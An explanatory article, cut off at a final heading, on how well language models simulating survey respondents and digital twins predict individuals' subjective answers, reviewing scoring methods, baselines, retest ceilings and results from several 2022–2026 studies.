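# Why language models that simulate survey respondents stall on people's subjective preferences

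## What is a simulated survey respondent, and how is it scored?

A simulated survey respondent is a large language model that answers survey questions as a particular person, or kind of person, would. A researcher gives the model a description of the respondent (the persona) and a question with its answer options (the item), then records which option the model chooses. The main attraction is cost. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes surveys that take months and thousands of dollars to field but that a model can approximate in minutes. Product teams, marketers and policy analysts already use such answers to make decisions.

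*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska et al., 2026) describes two common kinds of simulated respondent. In the first, the persona lists a few background traits, such as age, gender and education, and the model predicts how that type of person would respond. In the second, the persona contains a real individual's earlier survey answers, interview transcripts or other records, and the model predicts how that individual would respond. Researchers call the second kind a digital twin.

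Models often predict the average answer to a survey item roughly correctly, but they capture much less of how one person differs from another, especially on subjective questions, where the answer depends on a person's attitudes, feelings, values or tastes. The measured shortfall depends heavily on the scoring method, because several common scores are high even for predictions that contain no information specific to the person.

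### Where the idea came from

The method took its present form in *Out of One, Many* (2022), by Lisa Argyle and five co-authors. They turned the backgrounds of thousands of real participants in American political surveys into short first-person backstories and had GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, continue the text. They called the resulting set of simulated people a silicon sample. To simulate a vote, they ended each backstory with "In 2016, I voted for" and recorded the probability of each candidate's name. The model's average probability for Donald Trump was 0.432, compared with his share of 0.477 among the human respondents.

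Their claim was about groups. On the closed-ended survey questions, they did not expect each simulated answer to match that of the person being simulated, and they did not test whether it did.

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, first tested nine models without a persona on 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research polls. They compared the models' answers with those of the US public and of 60 demographic groups. On most topics, the models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Prompting a model to answer as a member of a given group usually brought its answers modestly closer to that group's overall answers.

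### One simulation, step by step

A language model takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In next-token training, developers adjust the model over an enormous body of text so that it assigns a high probability to the token that actually came next. The result is a base model, which can continue any document, including a half-completed questionnaire. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training, which uses example answers and rewards for responses that people prefer.

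Post-training matters here because a good assistant doesn't behave like a typical person. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that assistants tend towards positivity and subservience, so making a model more helpful can make it a worse simulator. One of the post-trained models that Santurkar and colleagues examined typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, even though people disagree on most of these questions. Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*, compared versions of six open models with and without post-training to show social scientists how much the choice of model matters.

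Much of the recent work on simulating survey respondents uses the *Twin-2K-500* dataset. To build it, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) paid 2,058 Americans to answer 500 questions over three waves, covering demographics, personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences and classic experiments on judgement. A fourth wave repeated 88 of the questions.

For each participant, the researchers withhold the answers to the 88 repeated questions from the model. They write out the participant's other answers as plain text, giving each question, its options and the choice made. This text is the participant's persona. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), which reports 19 later studies on the same pool of people and their twins, puts the length of such a persona at about 128,000 characters.

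Other personas are only a line long. To get answers typical of Democrats, Santurkar and colleagues tried three wordings: a preceding multiple-choice question about party with "Democrat" already filled in, a one-sentence self-description, and an instruction to answer as a Democrat would. Some teams use transcripts of long interviews instead. Every format leaves something out, so *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes every digital twin as lossy by design.

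The item comes next. For example, one Pew question asks how much the ease of legally obtaining guns contributes to gun violence, with the options (A) a great deal, (B) a fair amount, (C) not too much and (D) not at all.

The obvious way to get an answer is to let the model write a letter or number and have a program extract it, flagging any reply that matches no option. Chen and colleagues also had models write a probability for every option. Instead of using a written reply, Santurkar and colleagues looked up the probability that the model assigned to each letter as the next token. For the gun item with a Democrat persona, the natural logarithms of those probabilities were −0.6 for A, −0.8 for B, −13.4 for C and −14.8 for D. These convert to probabilities of about 0.549 for A, 0.449 for B and almost zero for C and D. Rescaled to sum to one, that is 55% on "a great deal" and 45% on "a fair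 amount".

If the study needs one answer per person, the researcher can take the most probable option or draw one at random according to the options' probabilities. Suppose a thousand Democrats share the same one-line persona. Taking the most probable option gives all thousand the answer "a great deal". Random draws give a more lifelike split of roughly 550 to 450, but which person gets which answer is random.

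Finally, the researcher converts the output into the survey's own coding and sets it beside what the person actually said.

### The average, the spread and the person

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) defines three levels of fidelity for judging whether a simulation has worked. It splits each person's answer into the item mean, which is the average human answer to that item, and that person's deviation from the mean. Some of the deviation is noise, since people do not answer the same question identically twice. Item-mean fidelity requires the average prediction to match the average human answer. Distributional fidelity also requires the predictions to have the same spread and shape as the human answers. Individual fidelity further requires each person's predicted deviation to match that person's actual deviation.

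Individual fidelity, or how well a model predicts each person's answer, is separate from how well it matches the group's distribution of answers. Suppose four people rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100, and a model predicts all four answers perfectly. Reassigning each prediction to a different person leaves the distribution unchanged but can lower accuracy. In the table, accuracy is 100 minus the average gap between prediction and answer.

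| | Anna | Ben | Carla | David | Mean | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 50 | |
| Perfect predictions | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 50 | 100 |
| The same predictions, shuffled | 40 | 80 | 20 | 60 | 50 | 70 |
| Item mean for everyone | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 80 |

The shuffled predictions are the same four numbers, so their mean and spread still match the human answers exactly, but their correlation with those answers is zero. They are also less accurate than predicting 50 for everyone, because variation unrelated to people's actual answers only adds error. A simulation can therefore reproduce the full distribution of a population's answers without containing any information about who gave which answer.

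Ahn and colleagues ran the same test on the predictions that Peng and colleagues had released. To measure individual fidelity they used de-meaned R². Write $z_{pi}$ for person *p*'s answer to item *i* on a 0–100 scale, $\hat{z}_{pi}$ for the prediction and $\bar{z}_i$ for the human item mean. Then

$$R^2_{\text{de-meaned}} = \text{Corr}^2\left(z_{pi} - \bar{z}_i,\ \hat{z}_{pi} - \bar{z}_i\right)$$

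over all pairs of person and item. With each prediction assigned to the right person, the figure was 4.44%. Ahn and colleagues then reassigned the predictions to other participants in the same study 10,000 times, and the figure never exceeded 0.036%. So the twins did contain some real information about individuals, but not much.

### Scores

The strictest common score is exact match, the share of answers that the model gets exactly right. It suits yes/no items but is harsh on a ten-point scale, where predicting 6 for someone who answered 7 counts the same as predicting 1.

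Many studies therefore give partial credit. They divide the gap between prediction and answer by the range of the scale and subtract the result from one. In an example from Peng and colleagues, a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, so accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 83.3%. For a yes/no item, the formula gives 1 for a match and 0 for a miss, which let Toubia and colleagues average yes/no and scaled items into one number.

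Bad predictions earn a lot of partial credit, so the usable part of the scale is much shorter than it looks. A uniformly random guess scores 75 on average when the person's true answer is in the middle of a long scale, because it lands a quarter of the scale away on average, and 50 when the true answer is at either end. Across the outcomes in Peng and colleagues' studies, random responses scored 62.9. In the Twin-2K-500 evaluation, random responses scored 59.2, the twins scored 71.7, and the participants themselves scored 81.7 when they answered the same questions again weeks later.

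Correlation across people within one item avoids this. It measures whether the people with higher predictions gave higher answers, and a prediction that is the same for everyone gets no credit. Some studies instead correlate one person's predictions and answers across questions. Questions differ in their average answer, so anyone who knows those averages will do well without knowing anything about the person. In the Peng data, Ahn and colleagues found that other participants' average answers correlated at 0.415 with a given person's answers across questions, compared with 0.350 for the digital twin's predictions.

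Correlation also has a limitation, because it ignores whether predictions are too high or too low overall. Peng and colleagues describe two people who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A persona with only demographics might predict 3 for both, while a full persona might predict 3 and 5. All four predictions are off by one point, so accuracy is identical, but only the full persona puts the two people in the right order.

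### Baselines

Chen and colleagues argue that an accuracy figure for individuals is meaningless unless we know what a simple predictor would score on the same people. Four such predictors come up often.

- Uniform guessing picks each option with equal probability. This is what "chance" usually means.
- The majority answer predicts the most common human response for everyone.
- The item-mean baseline predicts the average human response for everyone. Ahn and colleagues compute it from the other participants only, so that a person's own answer never leaks into the prediction.
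- A demographic baseline predicts from traits such as age, sex and education. Chen and colleagues built a lookup table that returns the most common answer among people with the same traits, and falls back on broader groups where it has no match. They fitted it on half of the human respondents and scored it on people from the other half.

As a check, Peng and colleagues also tested an empty persona, giving the same model the same question with no description of a person. It scored 73.4, compared with 62.9 for random responses and 74.8 for the full persona. The model therefore achieved nearly nine-tenths of the full persona's advantage over random responses without any information about the person.

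The majority-answer and item-mean baselines are useful for evaluating a model because if it scores no higher than a constant answer, its score gives no evidence that the persona had any effect. Both baselines need human answers to the item being simulated, and the point of simulating people is often that nobody has asked them yet. At least one team has left majority-answer baselines out of its comparison for this reason. This would be a good reason to omit them if they were meant to replace the model, but here they are only used to evaluate it.

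Suppose 70 of 100 people answer yes to a yes/no item and 30 answer no. Uniform guessing gets 50% right on average, and predicting yes for everyone gets 70%. A model that scores 68% beats chance by 18 points, but it could do so without knowing anything about any individual. If it predicts yes for a randomly chosen share *q* of people, its expected score is 0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*), which is 68% when *q* is 0.95. When *q* is 0.7, the simulated split matches the human split exactly, but the expected score is only 58%.

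A model can also score 68% when its predictions do partly track who says no. Suppose it predicts no for 40 people, and 19 of them said no, compared with the 12 expected from random selection. It gets 19 noes and 49 yeses right, which is again 68%, but its predictions now correlate with the answers at about 0.31. A correlation across people therefore distinguishes these two models, which have the same accuracy.

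Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that used simulated respondents. Of these, 35 tested only averages and 11 tested distributions. Only six compared predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions, and none of the six reported an item-mean baseline.

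## How accurately do models predict what a particular person will answer?

The simplest individual-level test is to give a model a few facts about a real respondent and check whether it picks that person's answer more often than a basic statistical predictor does. Chen and colleagues ran this test on two surveys. The first was the General Social Survey (GSS), which has tracked American attitudes since 1972. They used ten questions with two to four options each, on topics such as happiness, trust in other people, abortion, gun permits and confidence in banks, with about 100 respondents per question. Each persona listed the respondent's age, sex, race, highest degree, region, political views and party. The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and two of Meta's open Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

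The demographic lookup table, which lists common answers, got 58.9% right, and no language model beat it. Sonnet tied with it in its better run, and the small Llama model was worst at 49.6%. A logistic regression, a standard statistical method, reached 62.2% using the same seven traits. Guessing uniformly among the options would get about 39%, so the better language models were almost 20 points above chance.

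Differences of a point or two on this test don't mean much. When Chen and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, about a tenth of the predictions changed and Haiku's accuracy rose from 58.7% to 60.6%, which would put it slightly above the lookup table but still below the regression. It is fair to call the result for the larger models a tie.

The second survey was the World Values Survey (WVS), with respondents from 63 countries and 16 questions on topics like religion, corruption and immigration. Eleven of the questions used ten-point scales. The lookup table got 38.8% right. Models that had to give a single answer got between 17.0% and 24.9%, which is 13.9 to 21.8 points lower. Asking for a probability for every option helped, but the best result was still 11.1 points below the lookup table. The weakest result, Haiku's 17.0%, was close to the roughly 15% that uniform guessing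 would get.

The models also did worse than the lookup table when near misses earned partial credit. Their single answers were off by at least 1.83 scale points on average, compared with 1.74 for the table.

Part of the reason is that the models give the traits too much weight. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but explained up to 67% in the simulated answers. If conservatives and liberals mostly agree, a model that gives them different answers will predict less accurately than a table that gives nearly everyone the same answer.

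### Results without a human baseline

*SocioBench* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested fourteen models, including GPT-4o, on 555 questions from the International Social Survey Programme, which fields the same questionnaires in dozens of countries. The test sampled 5,000 respondents across ten topics. The models received each respondent's demographic profile and had to pick the exact answer that person gave. Their average accuracy ranged from 33.4% to 38.5%, compared with 22.1% for uniform guessing.

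The best model beats guessing by 16 points, but we can't tell from the study whether that gap reflects knowledge of individuals, because it has no majority-answer or demographic baseline. Wang and colleagues report that the human answers cluster on a few options, so predicting the most common answer for everyone would beat 22.1%, possibly by a lot.

The missing baseline also complicates comparisons between topics. The highest accuracy was 44.3% on citizenship and 36.2% on health, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the models' training text covers some topics better than others. But uniform guessing also scores higher on citizenship (25.9% against 21.2%) because those questions have fewer answer options, and this difference accounts for more than half of the gap in the models' accuracy.

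### How much could the traits tell anyone?

A model can fail to predict individuals because it uses the persona badly, or because the persona contains little useful information. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) tried to separate these explanations with a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees. The survey had 68 items on work performance, engagement and attitudes to change, all on five- or seven-point scales. The persona had eleven fields, including age, education, position, sector and how much the person's workplace had recently changed.

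They tested 47 ordinary language models and 14 "decision models", a type that became available in autumn 2026 and returns a probability for each option instead of text. Those probabilities amount to a forecast, which they scored with the ranked probability score. For an item with $K$ options,

$$\text{RPS} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\left(F_k - O_k\right)^2$$

where $F_k$ is the forecast probability that the person answers $k$ or lower, and $O_k$ is 1 if they did and 0 if they did not. Lower is better. Suppose someone answers 4 on a five-point scale. A forecast of 5%, 10%, 25%, 40% and 20% for the five options scores 0.056. A forecast that puts all its probability on 3, only one step away, scores 0.25. The score rewards a forecaster for admitting uncertainty.

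The baseline predicted the answers of 100 of the employees from how often the other 163 gave each answer, with no information about the person. All 14 decision models did worse than this baseline, by 6% to 55%, with a median of 20%. Uniform guessing was 42% worse than the baseline, so the median model was well ahead of guessing, but the worst model was behind it.

The models did worse than the baseline mostly because they were wrong about how employees in general answer, rather than about particular individuals. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė replaced each model's forecasts with its own average forecast, the same for every employee, the scores were about as bad, at 7% to 51% worse than the baseline.

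A regression on the eleven profile fields, fitted to real answers from the 163 other employees, improved on the baseline by only 1.0%. This is probably the most important number in the study, because it suggests that no predictor could have improved much on the baseline with such a short persona, though a more flexible method with more data might do somewhat better. The models ranked people about as well as the regression did. The average rank correlation within an item was 0.15 for the regression, 0.10 to 0.19 for the decision models and 0.10 to 0.20 for the ordinary models, which included releases as recent as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

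The ordinary models' forecasts were also far too confident. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had 31 of these models answer 20 times as each of up to 30 employees, and treated the spread of answers for each employee as a forecast. For every model, pooling the answers given for all the employees produced a better forecast of each person than using the answers given for that person alone.

### Twins built from hundreds of answers

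Seven or eleven traits may be too few. Peng and colleagues gave the models much more information about each person. They invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 people took part in at least one. Researchers from different fields designed the studies, which covered subjects including privacy, luxury goods, news, politics and hiring algorithms. Many of the materials were new, so a model could not simply repeat published findings from its training text. Before collecting the data, the researchers registered 164 outcomes, such as a person's willingness to share a particular article or apply for a particular job. Each participant's digital twin, running on GPT-4.1, then answered the same questions as the participant.

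Within each outcome, the correlation between the twins' answers and people's actual answers averaged 0.197, which means the twins accounted for about 4% of the variation between people. The correlation was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes, so the twins clearly contained some information, though not much, about who would answer higher.

The correlation of 0.197 slightly overstates how well the twins predict differences between individuals. An empty persona, with no description of anyone, had an average correlation of 0.080. This is possible because different participants in some studies saw different versions of a question, and a model can respond to the version without knowing anything about the participant. A persona with only 14 demographic traits reached 0.145, so hundreds of further answers about personality, reasoning and economic preferences added about 0.05.

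Giving the model the full persona instead of demographics alone did not detectably improve accuracy with partial credit, which was 74.8% with the full persona and 74.6% with demographics. Changing the settings also made little difference. Peng and colleagues tried other models and levels of randomness, and their best correlation was 0.232.

Some results were much better than the average. For the feeling of lacking control, the correlation was 0.105 with demographics alone and 0.555 with the full persona. The twins did worse than average on political outcomes and on questions where one answer looks more socially acceptable.

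In *Synthetic Personalities*, Leonard Kinzinger and Jochen Hartmann built digital twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has interviewed German households since 1984. The largest personas contained 766 answers per person, and three open models predicted the answers to 183 other questions. The best average correlation was 0.590, about three times the figure from the 19 new studies. The best accuracy, again with partial credit, was 78.8%. Removing the persona lowered accuracy from 76.2% to between 65% and 66% in the one configuration where they tested this.

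Kinzinger and Hartmann suggest that the results differ so much because the panel's questions reveal more about each person. I think what the twins had to predict matters more. Only seven of the 183 questions (3.8%) were about attitudes, values or personality. Many more were about work, housing and income, and more than a fifth were about migration and integration. The panel includes many refugees and other migrants, and a persona that mentions when someone came to Germany should make many of the migration questions easy to predict. The study provides good evidence that a model can fill gaps in a person's record, but very little about how well it predicts tastes and opinions.

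### Better than another person

One recent result looks much more favourable. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, wrote 28 short life stories covering a person's work, family, friendships, income and death. They paired the stories, varied details such as income and age at death, and asked Americans "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" About 2,900 people made nearly 30,000 choices. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then chose between the same pairs.

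GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61% of the time, while GPT-5.4 agreed with a given person about 66% of the time when it answered directly and 68% when it reasoned first.

The model predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did, but it had no information about the person, so this doesn't show insight into individuals. Another person's choice is a poor predictor. When people split 70 to 30 between two lives, two people chosen at random agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while always naming the more popular life is right 70% of the time. A model therefore needs only a decent sense of what most people prefer to do better than another person.

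The study's estimates fit this account. On average, about 71% of people chose the more popular life in a pair, so always predicting that choice would have been more accurate than GPT-5.4. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that the model identified the majority's true preference in 86% to 92% of pairs. That is impressive, since they had not yet published the human results and the model could not have copied them, but it only shows that the model can predict what people prefer on average.

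The model also had room to improve. People who saw the same pair again four weeks later made the same choice only 74% of the time, and the study's noise model treats about 30% of human choices as random. On that assumption, a predictor that knew each person's true preference would match about 85% of choices, because it would match the 70% that are not random and half of the rest. Abdel Haq and colleagues gave the model each person's age, gender, marital status and number of children, and then their answers to eight questions about attitudes to work, money, risk and long life. Neither meaningfully improved its predictions. They say their study cannot establish whether a model can reveal the preferences of specific individuals.

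### Are the baselines fair?

A defender of simulated respondents could object that the comparison heavily favored the baselines. Chen and colleagues fitted their lookup table to roughly 4,300 human answers per GSS question and 45,000 per WVS question, while the models received only a persona and the wording of the question.

This objection has some force as an argument about saving fieldwork. Predicting as accurately as a table built from thousands of interviews is a respectable result for a model that received none of them in its prompt, although its training text may well include decades of published GSS results. The objection also explains some of the large deficit on the WVS. The lookup table contains the most common answers in each country, and a model has no obvious way to infer whether Peruvians most often choose 1 or 3 on a ten-point scale.

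The baseline's access to human answers is not enough to defend the claim that models predict individuals, because it mainly helps the baseline predict how people in general answer an item. If the models captured substantial information about individuals, that should become visible once the baseline loses this advantage.

Some baselines have the advantage of using human answers, but this mostly doesn't explain why models predict individuals poorly. The correlation within an item, which ignores the item's average, was still only about 0.2 for the twins in the 19 new studies. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė removed the advantage more directly by mixing each decision model's forecasts with the human answer frequencies, in whatever proportion worked best on other respondents. The best mixtures gave the model a weight of only 5% to 25%, and their results ranged from 0.5% worse than the frequencies alone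 to 0.9% better. The empty persona doesn't have this advantage because it uses no human answers, yet it was nearly as accurate as the full persona.

Peng and colleagues calculate that the twins' average answer to a question was about as accurate as the average from ten real people, so a rough average doesn't require thousands of interviews.

### What "near chance" means

The table compares each accuracy figure with uniform guessing and with a predictor that uses little or no information about the person. The uniform-guessing figures for the GSS and WVS are based on the number of answer options. The scores in the last two rows include partial credit for near misses, so they are not comparable with the others.

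| Test | Uniform guessing | Simple predictor | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSS, 2–4 options (Chen and colleagues) | about 39% | 58.9% (demographic lookup) | 49.6–58.9% |
| WVS, mostly 10 options (Chen and colleagues) | about 15% | 38.8% (demographic lookup) | 17.0–27.7% |
| International social surveys (Wang and colleagues) | 22.1% | not reported | 33.4–38.5% |
| Life choices, 2 options (Abdel Haq and colleagues) | 50% | about 71% (majority answer) | 66–68% |
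| 19 new twin studies (Peng and colleagues) | 62.9% | 73.4% (empty persona) | 74.8% |
| German panel (*Synthetic Personalities*) | not reported | 65–66% (empty persona) | 76.2%; best 78.8% |

Models usually score well above chance, if chance means uniform guessing. A few of the weakest results, such as Haiku's on the WVS, are exceptions.

"Near chance" accurately describes how well models do at the narrower task of telling people apart on questions of attitude and preference. If a model has to pick which of two random people gave the higher answer to an item, guessing would be right half the time. When answers and predictions both follow a bell curve, a model whose predictions have a correlation of $r$ with the answers picks correctly with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(r)/\pi$. That probability is 56% for the twins in the 19 new studies, where $r$ = 0.197. It is 70% for the German twins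 at their best correlation of 0.590, but they mostly had to predict people's circumstances.

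## Is the missing part noise, or stable preferences the model does not capture?

The correlation between twins' predictions and people's answers may be weak because people answer many survey questions partly at random, in which case no predictor could do much better. Or people may hold steady views that the models fail to predict. We can't tell which from a single answer, because a careless 4 out of 5 looks the same as a considered one. We can find out by asking the same people the same questions again, and Ahn and colleagues analysed a dataset that contains such repeats.

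### Splitting an answer into parts

Suppose three people rate three statements from 0 (disagree completely) to 100 (agree completely), and would give the same ratings on any other day.

| | "I enjoy big parties" | "I like very spicy food" | "The rich should pay more tax" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80 | 25 | 80 |
| Ben | 40 | 50 | 80 |
| Carla | 60 | 45 | 50 |
| Item mean | 60 | 40 | 70 |

Subtracting the item mean from each rating leaves a deviation. Anna's deviations are +20, −15 and +10. They average +5, so she tends to give slightly higher ratings than the others overall. Ahn and colleagues call this average the person signal. Subtracting that average from each deviation leaves the part specific to one person and one statement, which they call the person-by-item signal.

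| | Deviations | Person signal | Person-by-item signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | +20, −15, +10 | +5 | +15, −20, +5 |
| Ben | −20, +10, +10 | 0 | −20, +10, +10 |
| Carla | 0, +5, −20 | −5 | +5, +10, −15 |

The squares of the nine deviations add up to 1,750. The person signal accounts for 150 of this and the person-by-item signal for 1,600, or 91%.

Now suppose a model knows every item mean and each person's general tendency, but has no idea who likes parties or spicy food. It predicts 65, 45 and 75 for Anna, the item means for Ben, and 55, 35 and 65 for Carla. The actual deviations $d$ and the predicted deviations $\hat{d}$ both average zero here, so

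$$R^2_{\text{de-meaned}} = \frac{\left(\sum d\,\hat{d}\right)^2}{\sum d^2 \sum \hat{d}^2} = \frac{150^2}{1750 \times 150} \approx 8.6\%$$

With partial credit for near misses, the same predictions have an accuracy of 87.8. Predicting the item mean for all three people also scores 87.8, so the model's information about Anna and Carla does not improve its accuracy over that baseline.

Real people don't repeat themselves perfectly. If Anna rates parties at 80 today and 70 next month, at least some of her answer was noise. Write $z_{pit}$ for person *p*'s answer to item *i* on occasion *t*. Then

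$$z_{pit} = \mu + \tau_i + \theta_p + \gamma_{pi} + e_{pit}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\tau_i$ is the gap between that average and the item's own mean, $\theta_p$ is the person signal, $\gamma_{pi}$ is the person-by-item signal and $e_{pit}$ is noise. (The full model also lets averages shift a little between occasions.) Anna's two answers can't show how much of her 80 was noise. But two answers each from a couple of thousand people are enough to estimate the variance of every part.

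### What people repeat a month later

The repeated answers come from Twin-2K-500. Toubia and colleagues ran the first three waves in successive weeks from 29 January 2025, then invited participants back for a fourth on 25 February. The fourth wave repeated a pricing study and 16 classic experiments on judgement. Everyone saw the same version of each experiment as before, so differences in the questions can't explain changed answers. The median gap between the original and repeated answers that Ahn and colleagues used was about four weeks.

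They kept only the 49 items that had an ordered scale with fixed endpoints. Ten ask how strongly the participant supports a policy, and ten ask what percentage of the public supports it. Another 21 come from experiments in which each participant saw only one version. The 49 do not include the pricing study's 40 yes/no purchase decisions, which are the closest the retest comes to measuring consumer taste. The results therefore describe policy opinions and judgements about hypothetical situations better than they describe what people like to buy.

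61.2% of the variance in deviations from the item means was stable across the two occasions, and 38.8% was noise. Most of the stable part, 54.8 percentage points, was person-by-item signal, meaning consistent differences in how people answered particular questions. Only 6.4 points were person signal, meaning a general tendency to give high or low answers.

The 61.2% is also the retest ceiling, the most that any predictor could explain. To see why, write a deviation as $d = s + e$, where $s$ is stable signal and $e$ is noise. The best possible predictor knows $s$ exactly but can't know $e$, and its squared correlation with the answers is

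$$\frac{\text{Var}(s)}{\text{Var}(s) + \text{Var}(e)} = 61.2\%$$

The correlation between people's deviations on the two occasions equals the same ratio, so a retest can be used to estimate the ceiling. A person's own earlier answer predicts the later one less well than this ceiling because the earlier answer is also noisy. The squared correlation between the two answers is 0.612², or about 37%.

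The digital twins, running on GPT-4.1-mini, had a de-meaned R² of 5.28%. That is about 9% of the ceiling and about 14% of what the person's own earlier answer explains. Of the roughly 95 points of variance the twins failed to explain, more were stable signal (56) than noise (39).

### Which part the twins recover

Ahn and colleagues also measured how much of each kind of stable signal the twins recovered. They estimated the variance of each component in the human answers $z$, in the predictions $\hat{z}$ and in the sum of the two, which gives the covariance for each component:

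$$\text{Cov}(z, \hat{z}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\text{Var}(z + \hat{z}) - \text{Var}(z) - \text{Var}(\hat{z})\right]$$

They used that covariance to calculate the share of the component that the predictions account for. They did the same with people's earlier answers, which the twins were never given.

| | Share of variance in deviations | Recovered by the person's earlier answer | Recovered by the twin |
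|---|---|---|---|
| Person signal | 6.4% | 88% | 32% |
| Person-by-item signal | 54.8% | 58% | 10% |
| Noise | 38.8% | | |

The twins did best on the smallest part, people's general tendency to answer high or low, capturing about a third of it. They captured only a tenth of the much larger signal that is specific to a person and a question, and most of that tenth came from the ten policy questions.

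An earlier answer falls short of 100% only because it is noisy, so a predictor that knew the stable signal would score above 58%. But someone simulating a survey they haven't run has no earlier answers to its questions. The comparison therefore shows that the stable signal is large, not that it can be inferred from other facts about the person. Some of it can be inferred, since a simple regression on the same records, trained on other participants' answers to each item, reached a de-meaned R² of 15.35%.

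The 19 new studies by Peng and colleagues asked each question only once, so they have no retest ceiling of their own. Ahn and colleagues assumed that 61.2% of the variance was stable there too, which meant the twins recovered 9.0% of the person-by-item signal. Even if only 30% of the variance were stable, the same predictions would have recovered only about a quarter of that signal, and if 70% were stable, a little under 8%.

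A more serious limitation is that the models are old. GPT-4.1-mini was already a small model when Toubia and colleagues used it in 2025. They also released seven variants with different prompts, formats or models, including the full GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and these ranged from 3.87% to 6.21%. None of these models is close to the best of late 2026. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė did test late-2026 models, but their eleven-field personas contained too little information to show what such a model could do with a long persona.

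In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) studied the same problem with a much larger sample but no retest. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer 15 attitude questions as each of 14,000 European Social Survey respondents, 500 from each of 28 countries. They also used the human data to estimate how a typical person with each respondent's profile would answer. Gemini's answers correlated at 0.59 with these estimates but at only 0.28 with the respondents' actual answers. For GPT-5-mini, the correlations were 0.55 and 0.26.

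Real people matched the typical answer for their profile less closely, with a correlation of 0.44, so the profile explained about 19% of the variation between them. A predictor that always gave the typical answer would have reached 0.44, and the two models captured roughly 35% to 40% of the variation that the profile could explain. No predictor that relied on the profile alone could explain the other 81% of the variation between people. Suchecki and Florès had only one answer per question from each person, so they couldn't divide that 81% into noise and stable opinion. They did check whether a model's own randomness could produce as much variation. When they generated answers repeatedly for the same persona, the variation between runs was only 12% of the human variation that the profile left unexplained.

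### How a twin can be 88% as accurate as the person

Toubia and colleagues presented their twins as a promising result. The twins predicted participants' answers 88% as accurately as the participants reproduced them. On much the same data, the de-meaned R² was 5.28%, which is hard to reconcile with reading the first figure as "88% of the way to a perfect copy."

Both figures are correct, but random guessing already reaches 72% of retest accuracy on the measure that gives 88%. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the evaluation, the twins reached 89.0%, slightly above the published figure, even though they were built from hundreds of each person's own answers. The item-mean baseline, which predicts the same answer to a question for everybody, reached 92.6%.

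The baseline gets so close because people's consistency is a lower bar than it sounds. Set the variance of the deviations at 100. Predicting the item mean misses by the whole deviation, so its mean squared error is 100. A person's earlier answer gets the stable part right, but it differs from the later answer by the noise of both occasions, so its mean squared error is 2 × 38.8, or 77.6. Taking square roots, the earlier answer's typical error is only about 12% smaller than the item mean's. A twin that knew each person's stable signal would have a mean squared error of 38.8 and would comfortably beat the person's own retest, so 100% of retest accuracy isn't the limit either. (These numbers are for squared errors on the 49 items. The published score uses absolute errors on a broader set, but the logic carries over.)

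The baseline's lead extends beyond this dataset. Ahn and colleagues made the same comparison on three others. One was the set of 19 new studies. Another was the 2016 American National Election Studies survey, using GPT-3 predictions that the *Out of One, Many* team had released for four attitude items. The third was SocSci210, a collection of 210 social science experiments, using a model that its developers had trained on 170 of them. The SocSci210 figures below cover the other 40.

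| Dataset and model | Model accuracy | Item-mean baseline | De-meaned R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 new studies, GPT-4.1 | 75.80 | 76.91 | 4.44% |
| Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1-mini | 72.65 | 75.56 | 5.28% |
| 2016 election survey, GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.77% |
| SocSci210, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 | 71.36 | 73.30 | 1.83% |

Accuracy is comparable only within a row because each dataset has its own scoring rules. The baseline had the highest accuracy in every row, by 1.1 to 2.9 points.

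Some of that lead comes from the baseline's access to human averages. In the 19 new studies, the twins' average answers correlated well with the human averages across items (0.774), but were off by 8.6 points on average on the 0–100 scale. Recalculating de-meaned R² after subtracting the model's own average for each item from its predictions removes these errors. This raised the figure only from 4.44% to 5.70%, so wrong averages explain little of the weakness of the individual signal. The shuffling test showed that this small signal is real.

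The election survey has the highest de-meaned R², but almost all of it comes from two closely related items. The squared correlation was 21.42% for ideology and 18.75% for party identification, compared with 5.22% for interest in politics and 0.05% for patriotism. GPT-3's predictions distinguished conservatives from liberals and Republicans from Democrats, but had almost no relation to how patriotic each person was.

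The classic judgement experiments are at the opposite extreme. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), by Wang, Hunt, Tang and Joseph, reanalysed 12 comparisons between experimental conditions in Twin-2K-500. It tested separately whether the twins reproduced each experiment's average effect and whether they carried any signal about individual respondents. Ahn and colleagues cite its median individual-level correlation as 0.028, which corresponds to explaining less than 0.1% of the variation between people.

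### What a stable answer measures
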